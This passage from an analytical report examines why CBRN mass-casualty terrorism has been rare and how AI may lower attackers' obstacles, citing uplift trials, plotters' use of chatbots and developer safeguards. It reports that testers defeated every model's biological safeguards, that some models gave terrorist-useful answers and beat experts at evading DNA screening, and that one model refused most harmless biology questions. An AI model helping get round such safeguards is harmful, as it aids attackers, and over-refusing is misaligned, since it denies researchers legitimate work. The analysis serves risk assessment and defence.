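Screening of DNA orders has almost no track record. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule. Tests have found weaknesses in screening, and AI may add to them. There seems to be no public case of a terrorist ordering DNA for a weapon, so screening can't explain much of why attacks have been rare.

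### How to credit a defence

The effect of a defence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A foiled plot therefore counts as a prevented mass-casualty attack only if it would otherwise have killed at least 1,000 people. Nobody can know that for a single plot, but an assessor can estimate how many attacks were prevented by multiplying the number of foiled plots by the chance that each would have succeeded. If the police stop 100 plots that each had a 1% chance of success, they prevent one attack on average, but if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, they prevent only a hundredth of an attack.

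The answer depends heavily on how many plots were serious. According to NDU Press (2018), many of the 517 cases then in START's database "are believed to have been attempts" at mass destruction. If even a tenth were, there would have been almost two serious attempts a year since 1990, as in the imagined worlds where ability is scarce or defences are strong. The well-documented cases include only two clear attempts. The gap may be partly due to plots that stayed secret and partly due to plotters who talked about killing thousands but never came close to doing so.

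Officials also have reasons to inflate the numbers. In *The Plots that Failed*, Erik Dahl (2011), a former naval intelligence officer who studies failed plots, reviews several checks on their claims. In one, researchers at Syracuse University followed the cases of people whom the US government had identified as international terrorists in the five years after September 2001. Only about one in five cases ended in a conviction. In 2003 President Bush listed a group near Buffalo among the al-Qaeda cells the authorities had broken up. Its members had trained at an al-Qaeda camp but were not plotting anything when the FBI arrested them.

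Undercover operations are harder to assess. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) describes 12 plots that the authorities knew about from the moment someone voiced an intention but allowed to continue until the attack itself. In most of them, undercover officers supplied fake weapons, so the attack could not have killed anyone. The police deserve credit for preventing deaths in those cases only if the same people would otherwise have found a real supplier, and a trial is not designed to establish that.

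Defences can also overlap. If the police arrest a plotter whom a border guard would have caught a week later, the arrest makes little difference by itself, although the two defences together may make a large one.

Deterrence causes the opposite error, because it can prevent an attack without leaving a foiled plot to count. Dahl quotes Jenkins's remark that "It is difficult counting events that don't occur." Plotters called off only nine of the 176 unsuccessful plots against Americans that Dahl collected, but abandoned plots are also the least likely to become public. The security scholar Michael Levi would expect many more abandoned plots. Times Higher Education's *Fear the attacker but don't panic* summarises his book *On Nuclear Terrorism* as arguing that a terrorist interested in nuclear weapons is probably "failure-averse" and short of resources. Even moderately good defences may make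 such a group give up. In the earlier model, where a group tries only if *pV > C*, defences lower the chance of success (*p*) and raise the cost (*C*), so they most affect groups that were already close to giving up.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) argued that official American assessments concentrated on vulnerabilities and worst cases, with little analysis of what real adversaries could do or wanted to do. On that approach, closing a gap always looks like a large gain in safety, even if nobody was able to exploit it.

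### How plots came to light

Most evidence about interdiction comes from ordinary terrorism in the United States. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examined 86 plots against American targets from 1999 to 2009, all meant to cause casualties or destroy critical infrastructure. The authorities or the public foiled 68 (79%), and the other 18 reached execution. Only seven of the 86 involved CBRN weapons.

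Strom and colleagues then looked for the first clue in each foiled plot. Law enforcement agencies supplied it in 35 cases, members of the public in 20 and intelligence agencies in 13. In 12 cases, the clue emerged while officers were investigating an apparently unrelated crime, such as a robbery. Only three cases fitted the popular idea of analysts who "connect the dots" between scattered records. These figures probably understate the importance of secret intelligence work, because they all come from public sources.

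Dahl reached a similar result with a different list of plots. Of the 89 domestic plots that outsiders stopped, 66 involved informants, undercover agents or tips from the public. Intercepted communications played a part in 11, and chance encounters with the police in eight. A plot could fall into more than one category.

The share of foiled plots stopped by the public varies widely between studies. According to the Office of Justice Programs' *Protecting Against Mass Attacks*, public reporting stopped almost two thirds of the foiled plots in a collection that covered both personal and political motives. In START's data on jihadist plots, tips from families and communities were the main reason for only 17% of the foiled cases, compared with 65% for surveillance and informants. One likely reason for the difference is that the FBI was already watching for jihadists, while only friends and relatives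 were watching most of the other plotters.

CBRN plots seem to come to light differently. In Binder's data, informants, undercover agents and stings revealed fewer of them than chance encounters did. *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry*, which uses an earlier edition of the same database, found that interdictions often followed searches on probable cause or surveillance, and often had no known explanation. Binder suspects that many of those searches began with a surveillance tip that the authorities did not disclose. Some plots are discovered by accident. In one case in the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), a tax agent who had infiltrated an anti-government organisation identified the suspect.

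If chance revealed many of these plots, their discovery is weak evidence that defences work. Suppose that police have a one in ten chance of discovering a plot by accident, and that nothing else would reveal it. For every ten plots discovered this way, about 90 others would have gone unnoticed. None of those 90 killed 1,000 people, so they must have failed or stopped for reasons unrelated to the police.

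Binder's figures over time point to the same conclusion. After a sharp drop in 2006, the number of CBRN plots that never became attacks rose again from 2008 to 2012 and from 2015 to 2020. The second rise included 36 abandoned or interdicted plots and coincided with the Islamic State's expansion of its operations abroad. This rise began one to two years after the group's own attacks increased and ended one to two years after they collapsed.

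If these swings follow changes in enforcement, as Binder thinks, the authorities can find such plots when they look for them. But they must then have missed some in years of looser enforcement, and those did not become mass-casualty attacks either. Another possible explanation for the lag is that the Islamic State turned to plots abroad as it came under pressure at home. In that case the count rose partly because there were more plots to find.

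### Places and periods with weak defences

If defences were the main obstacle, groups should have done much better where defences were weak. Three groups had years of relative freedom: Aum in Japan before 1995, al-Qaeda in Afghanistan before the invasion, and the Islamic State in Mosul. None of them carried out a mass-casualty attack with a CBRN weapon. This is probably the best evidence that the police don't deserve most of the credit for the rarity of such attacks.

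Evidence from weakly policed places tells us less about control of materials, which can restrict groups even where there are no police. Al-Qaeda had a haven in Afghanistan but no suitable pathogen. Weakly policed places also tend to lack reliable electricity, good laboratories and people with scientific training, so a group that escapes the police may lose other things it needs. Mosul had more of these than most such places, but it was under air attack.

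Nuclear material allows a comparison between periods of weaker and stronger security. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, some of its nuclear sites were badly guarded for years, and thieves stole small quantities of material. Aum had money and Russian followers, but it tried and failed to get nuclear material at the time. Its failure suggests that material was hard to buy even when security was weakest. But one failed attempt doesn't show that the later improvements were unnecessary, since a better-connected group might have succeeded.

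American counterterrorism became much more intensive after the attacks of September 2001. Dahl's list has 55 unsuccessful plots from 1987 until the attacks and 121 in the nine years after them, a rise from fewer than four a year to about 13. More people may have been plotting, or the FBI may have been finding a larger share of the plots. The United States had no CBRN attack that killed 1,000 people in either period, so the change in policing made no visible difference to the number of such attacks.

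In a later study of the Department of Homeland Security, Dahl found that traditional law enforcement had prevented the vast majority of failed attacks, and took this as a sign that policing at home protects Americans more than war abroad. The evidence for policing is good, but a list of foiled plots is biased against the war because it omits any plots that soldiers prevented before anyone began them, for example by destroying a training camp. The invasion of Afghanistan is one of the few defences that certainly stopped a serious attempt.

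### Defences after a release

Public health is the only defence in the table that acts after an attack has happened. COVID-19 was not an attack, but it tested this defence severely. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators in several countries authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December, far faster than for any earlier vaccine. By then the official worldwide death toll was well over 1.5 million.

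A good response to COVID-19 greatly reduced deaths. New Zealand, for example, closed its borders early and recorded about 25 deaths in 2020. But the worldwide toll still far exceeded 1,000. If someone released a disease that spread as easily, public health measures could therefore limit the number of deaths but not prevent a mass-casualty attack.

Medicine can do more against a weapon that does not spread from person to person. In 2001 American health officials recommended antibiotics to about 10,000 people who might have been exposed to anthrax from the letters. Nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have fallen ill. If treatment keeps the death toll down, an assessor who looks only at deaths may wrongly conclude that the attacker failed to make an effective weapon.

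Nobody is known to have released a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, so these defences could have helped prevent a deliberate one only by deterring people from trying. COVID-19 may have weakened that deterrent effect by showing how much damage a disease can do. But it also showed that a pandemic harms the attacker's own side, which Forest counts among the reasons most groups would avoid causing one.

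### Who gets caught

The plotters the police catch may be the least able. Suppose 90 of every 100 plots are clumsy and ten are skilled, and the police stop 90% of the clumsy plots but only 20% of the skilled ones. They would stop 83 of the 100, slightly more than the share Strom and colleagues found, and still miss eight of the ten most dangerous plots.

A list of only failed plots can't show whether defences work. Dahl acknowledges that informants may be just as common in plots that succeeded, in which case finding them in failed plots would prove little. *American jihadi terrorism* (2016) notes that few studies had directly compared successful and unsuccessful plots. Strom and colleagues included both, and found that the authorities had earlier clues that could have led them to seven of the 18 plots that reached execution. In four of these seven, including the attacks of September 2001,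 officials did not fully follow up or share the clues.

The seven CBRN plots they examine include the anthrax letters, which reached their targets. If the FBI was right about the sender, nobody stopped the plotter with by far the most expertise. This is only one case, but it is what the selection problem would lead us to expect.

People who work alone are also harder to catch. In the data from Strom and colleagues, nearly 30% of plots by individuals reached execution, compared with 16% of plots by groups. START's jihadist study gives a much higher figure, with 63% of actual or possible "lone wolves" having some success. That figure is misleadingly high, partly because START excludes anyone who met people they took for fellow believers, which would rule out many of those caught after confiding in an undercover officer. Two thirds of the study's plots involved a single person, but only 14%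 involved a lone wolf by this definition.

The selection problem has a limit, however, because a chemical attack that killed 1,000 people could not stay hidden. Suppose that the police miss 80% of skilled groups, and that half of the groups they miss would produce a working weapon. Each skilled attempt then has a 40% chance of becoming a mass-casualty attack, and the chance that six such attempts would all fail is less than 5%. The absence of any such attack since 1990 is therefore hard to reconcile with more than about six skilled attempts. Skilled groups have probably been very rare, even counting those the police missed, so the police's success against everyone else is a poor guide to how they would do against a skilled group.

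Attackers will change their methods. CTC Sentinel (2025) describes terrorism and counterterrorism as an "interactive and iterative game" in which each side tries to defeat or get round the other's measures. A defence that worked in one decade may fail in the next because plotters have studied it.

### How difficulty helps the police

A good reply to the selection problem is that a difficult plot gives the authorities more chances to stop it. According to the Arms Control Association's review of his book, Levi reasons that terrorists have to complete every stage of a nuclear plot, so the defence needs to succeed at only one. Several mediocre defences can therefore add up to a good one.

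Suppose a plot involves 40 purchases, meetings and other risky moments, each with a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance of avoiding exposure throughout is 0.95^40, or about 13%. With 20 such moments, it is about 36%. Anything that halves the number of risky moments nearly triples the plotters' chance of staying hidden, even if the police are no worse at detecting plots. The first table of imagined worlds left out this effect. If the same change also made the weapon ten times as likely to work, the rate of attacks would rise about 28-fold, not tenfold.

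Multiplying the risks is valid only if they are independent, but a careful plotter is careful throughout and looks for the route where the defences are weakest. The risks also differ in size, and plotters were much more likely to be exposed by other people than by their purchases. Strom and colleagues found that stockpiling of weapons or materials was not the first clue in any of the 68 foiled plots, though it often confirmed a suspicion later. Twenty-four of the plots first came to light because a member of the public reported them or because a plotter approached an informant or undercover agent.

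CBRN plots may be somewhat different, since unusual materials attract more attention than guns do, as the Cologne plotter's online purchases reportedly did. But seeking expert help probably exposes a group more than anything it buys, because it has to approach strangers and tell them enough that they can help. A group that no longer needed to recruit a specialist would have solved a technical problem and also avoided one of its greatest risks of being discovered.

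Simple attacks provide a rough check on this reasoning. START found that American authorities foiled more of the jihadists' bombings, while more of the armed assaults succeeded, and a shooting usually takes less preparation than a bomb. Strom and colleagues also found more than 135 attacks on property by animal rights and environmental activists, and nobody had foiled any of them. Police gave these crimes a lower priority, and a foiled act of vandalism may never reach the news, so the number of steps in an attack is only part of the explanation.

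Difficulty also slows a group down. Clark and Guarrieri (2021) model a CBRN plot as a random process in which the plotters may move on to the next stage, give up or be caught. A much simpler version shows why speed matters. In it, a group never gives up, has a steady 2% chance a year of completing its weapon, and faces a 30% chance a year of discovery. The chance that it finishes first is roughly 2 in 32, or 6%. If nobody were looking for it, it would eventually succeed. If its chance of finishing were 30% a year and the risk of discovery stayed the same, it would finish first about half the time.

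This makes it hard to tell how much of the rarity of attacks is due to attackers' lack of capability and how much is due to defences. In the example, the police do well because the group is slow, but its slowness would matter less if they weren't looking for it. Aum was able to work slowly and still carry out attacks largely because the police were not looking for it.

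## Which obstacles AI lowers, on the evidence so far

Most research on AI and CBRN weapons concerns information and hands-on skill, because researchers can test both with volunteers. They can't run trials on terrorists' secrecy or motives, so the evidence on those comes from arrests, interviews and AI companies' records. Assessors therefore know most about how much AI helps paid students with an unfamiliar task, and have to judge how far those results apply to attackers.

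### Information

The earliest controlled studies found little effect from AI. Chan and colleagues cite two from 2024, by OpenAI and RAND. OpenAI's 100 participants did at most slightly better with GPT-4 than with the internet alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without AI. Both studies are now only of historical interest because the models they tested are several generations old.

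Studies of 2025 models found that AI helped much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9 times). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that both groups answered. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have been less than the novices had. Only ten novices did all the written and multiple-choice questions.

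The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices must sometimes have ignored good advice or asked poor questions, so a more practised user might gain more.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar effect. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for a virology procedure, compared with a group that had only the internet. The difference in success rates is smaller than that ratio may suggest. If a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, for example, a little over half of the AI group would have. Zhang and colleagues report that novices also gained notably from Anthropic's models in the company's own small trials on acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under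 stricter safeguards.

The groups that failed could get written information more easily than most other things they needed, so the obstacle AI most clearly lowers may be the one that stopped the fewest of them. But a chatbot can also answer follow-up questions, which lets it advise on a particular problem, as a manual rarely does.

### Hands-on skill

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of AI assistance with laboratory work, a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or were short.

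The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. A random draw gave 77 of them access to AI and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with no teaching except on safety. Participants worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that together represent building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block hazardous questions, so refusals are unlikely to explain the results.

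The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial had too few successes to measure the size of AI's effect precisely. Its figures are compatible both with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could substantially change the comparison. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

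The AI group did better on most of the finer measures. In that group, 69% succeeded at keeping cells alive, against 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it is the best single estimate of how mid-2025 models affected novices' success in the lab.

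Almost everyone had expected a larger effect. The organisers planned the trial assuming that 19% would finish without AI and 40% with it. A panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%.

Some of the participants' reports fit the idea that hands-on skill is hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better at keeping cells alive. But that task is supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, and more than half of the internet group succeeded without a teacher or a chatbot. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, which begins with a problem that a computer could solve.

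### Wrong advice

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' notebooks and conversations to find out why so few had assembled the DNA correctly. The participants first had to choose the right pieces from a supply that included wrong ones. The original analysis recorded that 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials, but only 12 of them produced the right result. On those figures, nearly four in five failed at the lab work, which makes lack of skill look like the main obstacle.

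According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice on a step that needed no manual skill.

If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Bad advice was also only part of the problem, since 17 of the 29 people who had everything right on paper still failed.

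Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the worst mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They think a new trial could therefore show more uplift. This inference is reasonable, but it is based on testing the models' advice, not on watching novices follow it. One of the researchers, Nelly Mak, also helped write SecureBio's argument that lab inexperience is a weak barrier, so the reanalysis supports a position she already held. However, the recount is easy to check against the notebooks.

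No trial comparable in size to the Active Site trial appears to have tested 2026 models yet. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, puts that trial's cost at $1.9 million and says that a large trial of this kind took four people more than a year. By the time the results of such a trial are published, the models it tested are out of date. METR also asked how anyone could search hundreds of pages of conversations for wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues later did this for one task.

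AISI is more positive about AI's help with laboratory work. It says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no figures, and the heavier users may have succeeded more often because they were more persistent with the experiment as well as the model. The Active Site trial found no link between use and success.

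### Expert judgement

Attackers have most clearly lacked the ability to work out why something failed and what to do next. AI models do very well on written tests of diagnosing failures. AISI reports that every advanced model it tests now beats human experts at answering questions about failed experiments, and that the best models score almost 90% higher than the experts' score of 44%. Chan and colleagues describe another test, in which the leading model answered 43.8% of specialised virology questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working in their own areas.

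Deciding what to do next is harder for AI agents. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records of real drug and genomics projects up to a point where the laboratory had to make a decision, then compared their choices with what the laboratory did. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge.

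The benchmark has only 20 tasks, and a choice that differs from the laboratory's may still be good. OpenAI has since released a newer model. Still, the result suggests that in September 2026 AI could supply much of an expert's knowledge, but not reliably an expert's judgement.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices also may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, while someone with training can do both. For the same reason, Chan and colleagues expect people with some university biology to gain more from AI than novices. If they are right, the trials may have studied the wrong people. People with half a biology degree are closer to having what an attack requires, and they far outnumber experts.

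AI might also reduce the need for hands-on skill by running the equipment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and direct the machines that carry it out. Humans built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. Turner notes that the study does not show that novices could do dangerous work this way. For now, an attacker who lacked the skill would need specialised equipment instead, which might suit a rich group like Aum but would not help someone working alone in a flat.

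Developers are starting to test for this. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, reports that OpenAI's latest safety document includes an outside evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out by itself, using harmless organisms. A simulation is unlikely to reproduce everything that goes wrong in a real laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) similarly notes that benchmarks based on images from scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous results of ordinary work.

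### Planning, and what plotters have done with AI

The evidence on planning comes from real cases, which are stronger evidence that violent people use AI than that AI helps them.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has counted at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026, analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a supporting role. It opens with a Montreal teenager whom police arrested in August on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with AI's help.

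Eleven plots in less than two years is a minimum, since investigators do not always find or disclose a suspect's chatbot conversations. The count is also weak evidence of uplift, because as chatbots become ordinary tools, like phones and search engines, more plots will involve them whether or not they help. To show uplift, a researcher would have to compare these plots with similar ones that did not involve AI and see which got further.

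ICCT also cites Cambridge University interviews with members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. The members said they used chatbots to make their explosives more powerful and improve their tactics, and that jihadist groups gave their regional affiliates training and guidelines on AI. This is the most direct account of an armed group benefiting from AI, though it relies on militants' own descriptions and concerns conventional weapons.

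Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports something similar from MI5, Britain's domestic security service. In a speech and answers to the press in October, MI5's head, Ken McCallum, said the service had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, but he did not say that it had worked.

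McCallum said that the greatest concern about misuse was terrorists developing biological weapons or even creating new pathogens, which could "change the stakes", according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). His warning is a forecast, since Reuters reports no case behind it. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* is also a forecast, making nine predictions about how such an attack might happen. As an intelligence chief, McCallum may know of secret cases, but an assessor who counted his warning as an observed case would repeat the mistake that Leitenberg found in the reporting on Aum.

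Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cases of biological misuse. It describes the operations as the most notable the company found, not typical ones. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one biological case, in which someone asked Claude for help with a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The company's systems blocked the request.

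Grant applicants ask a funder to examine their work, which Aum and al-Qaeda did not do. The request may have been for dangerous research by a legitimate scientist, or a cover for something worse. Either way, it is poor evidence that terrorists are using AI to make biological weapons, though someone who read only the headline might well think it showed that.

Taken together, the observed cases involve reconnaissance, explosives and tactics. The cases in which AI gives a terrorist a CBRN weapon are still forecasts.

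### Organisation

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, assess how AI could change the number, success rate and severity of attempts at catastrophic terrorism. They judge it "likely or probable" (roughly 55% to 75% on the British intelligence scale they use) that AI help with planning will raise the number of attempts and their success rate. They are confident only about the direction of the change, and they assume that attackers will have access to capable models.

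They are less confident that AI will help groups coordinate, because this has no precedent. AI could do some tasks that usually require trained staff, and Chan and colleagues think that organised groups could pool their skills and equipment to turn better information into real capacity.

It is less clear that AI would fix Aum's internal problems, such as members' fear of giving Asahara bad news. A chatbot's answers might have shown him that the biological programme was failing. But he already had people who could have told him that, and a group that punishes bad news could ignore a chatbot's warning as easily as a doctor's. The Active Site trial did not test this, because every participant worked alone.

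AI may help attackers more by making it unnecessary to have an organisation than by improving one.

### Secrecy

A plotter could use AI to avoid the risk of recruiting a specialist. Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI combines the adaptability of a human adviser with "the operational security of working alone".

But a conversation with a commercial chatbot leaves a record that the company can read and the police may find later. The advice that Islamic State commanders gave the plotters in Sydney left a similar record.

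A plotter who uses an open-weight model leaves much less evidence, because anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computer, where no company monitors the conversations. AISI put the gap between the best open and closed models at four to eight months in late 2025, so an unmonitored model may be able to do within a year what a closely monitored one can do today. But a careful plotter who chose an open model for privacy would have to accept worse advice than the best closed models could give.

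There is no good evidence on which effect is larger. The known cases can't settle it, because a plotter who used AI to avoid telling anyone would probably be missing from ICCT's count.

### Motive

AI could change how many people attempt mass-casualty attacks even if it does not change what anyone wants, because people decide whether to try partly based on how easy a weapon seems to get.

In the Active Site trial, people in the AI group started more of the tasks than people in the internet group, but finished the core sequence no more often. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. If plotters behave like this, AI will lead to more attempts before it leads to more successes, and people who have not yet tried it will be the most impressed by it. These are minor findings,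 and starting a paid exercise is very different from starting a plot, so they are only a hint. Additional failed attempts would still give the police more to find, and some might injure people.

AI may also affect whether people want to attack. ICCT cites research arguing that chatbots are built in ways that reinforce radicalisation, and other work on grievances AI could create, such as lost jobs and isolation. It mentions AI companies' executives and data centres as possible new targets. These grievances might well lead to more violence, but attacking an executive or a data centre requires a gun or a bomb. The grievances would make mass-casualty attempts more frequent only if some of the aggrieved wanted to kill indiscriminately.

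Substitution could even lead attackers away from CBRN weapons. Boko Haram members said chatbots had helped them with explosives, which they already knew how to use. That fits Olvera's argument that AI gives most attackers no new reason to switch weapons.

Once a useful skill spreads, violent groups can adopt it quickly. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022. The researchers attribute such transfers so far to human skill rather than AI. Drones also suited what the cartels were already doing, whereas a contagious disease would not.

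### What AI does to defence

AI developers now provide another defence by training models to refuse dangerous requests, using other models to monitor conversations, and banning users. Anthropic says it also shares intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. This monitoring happens when a plotter asks for expert help, so it may restore some of the risk of exposure that AI removes.

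AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. Its experts took ten minutes to defeat the biological safeguards of one leading model, but more than seven hours to defeat those of another released six months later. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Safeguards against biological misuse have improved more than those in other areas, but some recent models' safeguards are still easy to defeat. AISI has seen much less progress with open-weight models, whose safeguards a user can remove.

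Protection was uneven in other tests. ICCT reports that when the organisation Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, a third gave answers useful to a terrorist. Nearly 90% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. Those were models from 2025, and companies have tightened their biological safeguards since.

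Tight safeguards also hinder defenders. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests of models from ten developers, using 542 prompts that range from the most dangerous topics to harmless biology. Most models' scores barely changed between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions rose from about 37% to 57%. Before that, the model apparently refused most of the harmless questions in the test, including some a vaccine researcher might need to ask.

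Blocked requests, like foiled plots, are hard to count as prevented attacks, because a company that blocks someone rarely learns what they would have done. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they benefit from publicity about successful blocks. The best evidence for these safeguards is therefore how long AISI's experts took to defeat them, which does not depend on guessing anyone's intentions.

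AI may also weaken older defences. Chan and colleagues cite a benchmark on which every AI agent tested beat the median expert at tasks that included evading DNA-order screening. Some developers of specialised biology tools keep them private to prevent misuse, and AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If they can, keeping a tool private offers less protection. Chan and colleagues also note that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring. Safeguards in a model do little to stop someone who already has the skill and access.

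Governments hope to use AI for defence too. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced in October that the British government and companies would commit up to £300 million to a laboratory that will use AI to make the country more resilient to biological threats. If AI speeds up the detection of outbreaks or the design of vaccines, it could reduce deaths from both released pathogens and natural diseases. The laboratory is too new to have shown results.

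### The evidence by obstacle

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far tests of AI models are from estimating real-world risk. The gap varies by obstacle. The ratings below are judgements of how well the evidence supports the stated direction. A strong rating does not mean a large effect on the number of attacks.

| Obstacle | Direction of AI's effect | Strength of evidence |
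|---|---|---|
| Information | Lowers it substantially | Strong for written tasks, from several controlled studies |
| Basic hands-on skill | Probably lowers it a little; 2026 models may do more | Moderate for 2025 models, from one trial of 153 novices; weak for 2026 models |
| Expert judgement | Lowers it in part; better at explaining failures than at choosing the next step | Moderate on written tests; almost none from the bench |
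| Materials and equipment | Unclear | Very weak; the main trial supplied both |
| Planning | Probably lowers it | Strong that plotters use AI; weak that it makes them more successful |
| Organisation | Unclear for groups; may let some people do without one | Very weak |
| Secrecy | Both ways: fewer people to tell, but more records unless the model is private | Weak |
| Motive | May raise the number of attempts | Very weak |
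| AI developers' safeguards | Add a new obstacle, mainly for biology and mainly on closed models | Moderate that they slow people down; weak that they have prevented an attack |
| Older defences | Both ways: may weaken screening, may speed up the response to an outbreak | Weak |

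## From the historical record to an estimate of AI's effect

To estimate AI's effect, an assessor has to combine the evidence about AI with a judgement about why attacks have been rare so far.

### Five steps

The assessor first defines the event by the kind of weapon, the attackers, the number of deaths and the period. Published casualty thresholds differ enormously. Righetti models epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people. California's law on AI catastrophes covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the world's population. An estimate for one of these events is of little use for estimating the others.

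The assessor then sets a baseline, the yearly rate of attacks to expect without AI. The 35 years without a mass-casualty attack suggest an upper bound of about 8.6% a year but no lower bound, so the assessor has to choose a figure and explain the choice.

Next, the assessor weights each explanation for the rarity of attacks by how well it fits the evidence from failed plots. Under each explanation, the assessor applies AI's effect to the attempt rate, the chance that the weapon works and the chance that nobody stops it, capping both probabilities at 1. Finally, the assessor reports a range, including the result under each explanation and the weighted average.

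*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses a similar six-step method, which Murray and colleagues published in 2025. The method has no separate step for weighing explanations of the past, although the weight given to each explanation can change the estimate a great deal.

### The three worlds with AI

The three imagined worlds each start with 0.01 expected attacks a year, or one a century. Suppose AI makes a working weapon ten times as likely, up to a maximum probability of 1. In the last column, AI also doubles the attempt rate. All the inputs are invented.

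| World | Attacks per year before AI | Weapon ten times as likely to work | Attempts also double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Capability | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Motive | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.01 | 0.047 | 0.093 |
| Average after five unhindered failures | 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.19 |

Half of the weapons already work in the defence and motive worlds, so AI has its full tenfold effect only in the capability world.

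The bottom row uses the weights implied by five attempts that failed for technical reasons without anyone interfering, which are 94% for the capability world and about 3% for each of the others. With the same assumptions about AI, these weights double the estimate, which is about the same effect as doubling the number of attempts.

The real evidence doesn't justify so much confidence in the capability world. Aum Shinrikyo's and al-Qaeda's failures favour it by at most about 4 to 1, which would give it a weight of 66% and bring the estimate to 0.073. But only two serious attempts are known, while about 70 would be expected in the capability and defence worlds. If the assessor thinks this record is ten times as probable in the motive world as in the other two, the capability world's weight falls to about 26% and the estimate to 0.041.

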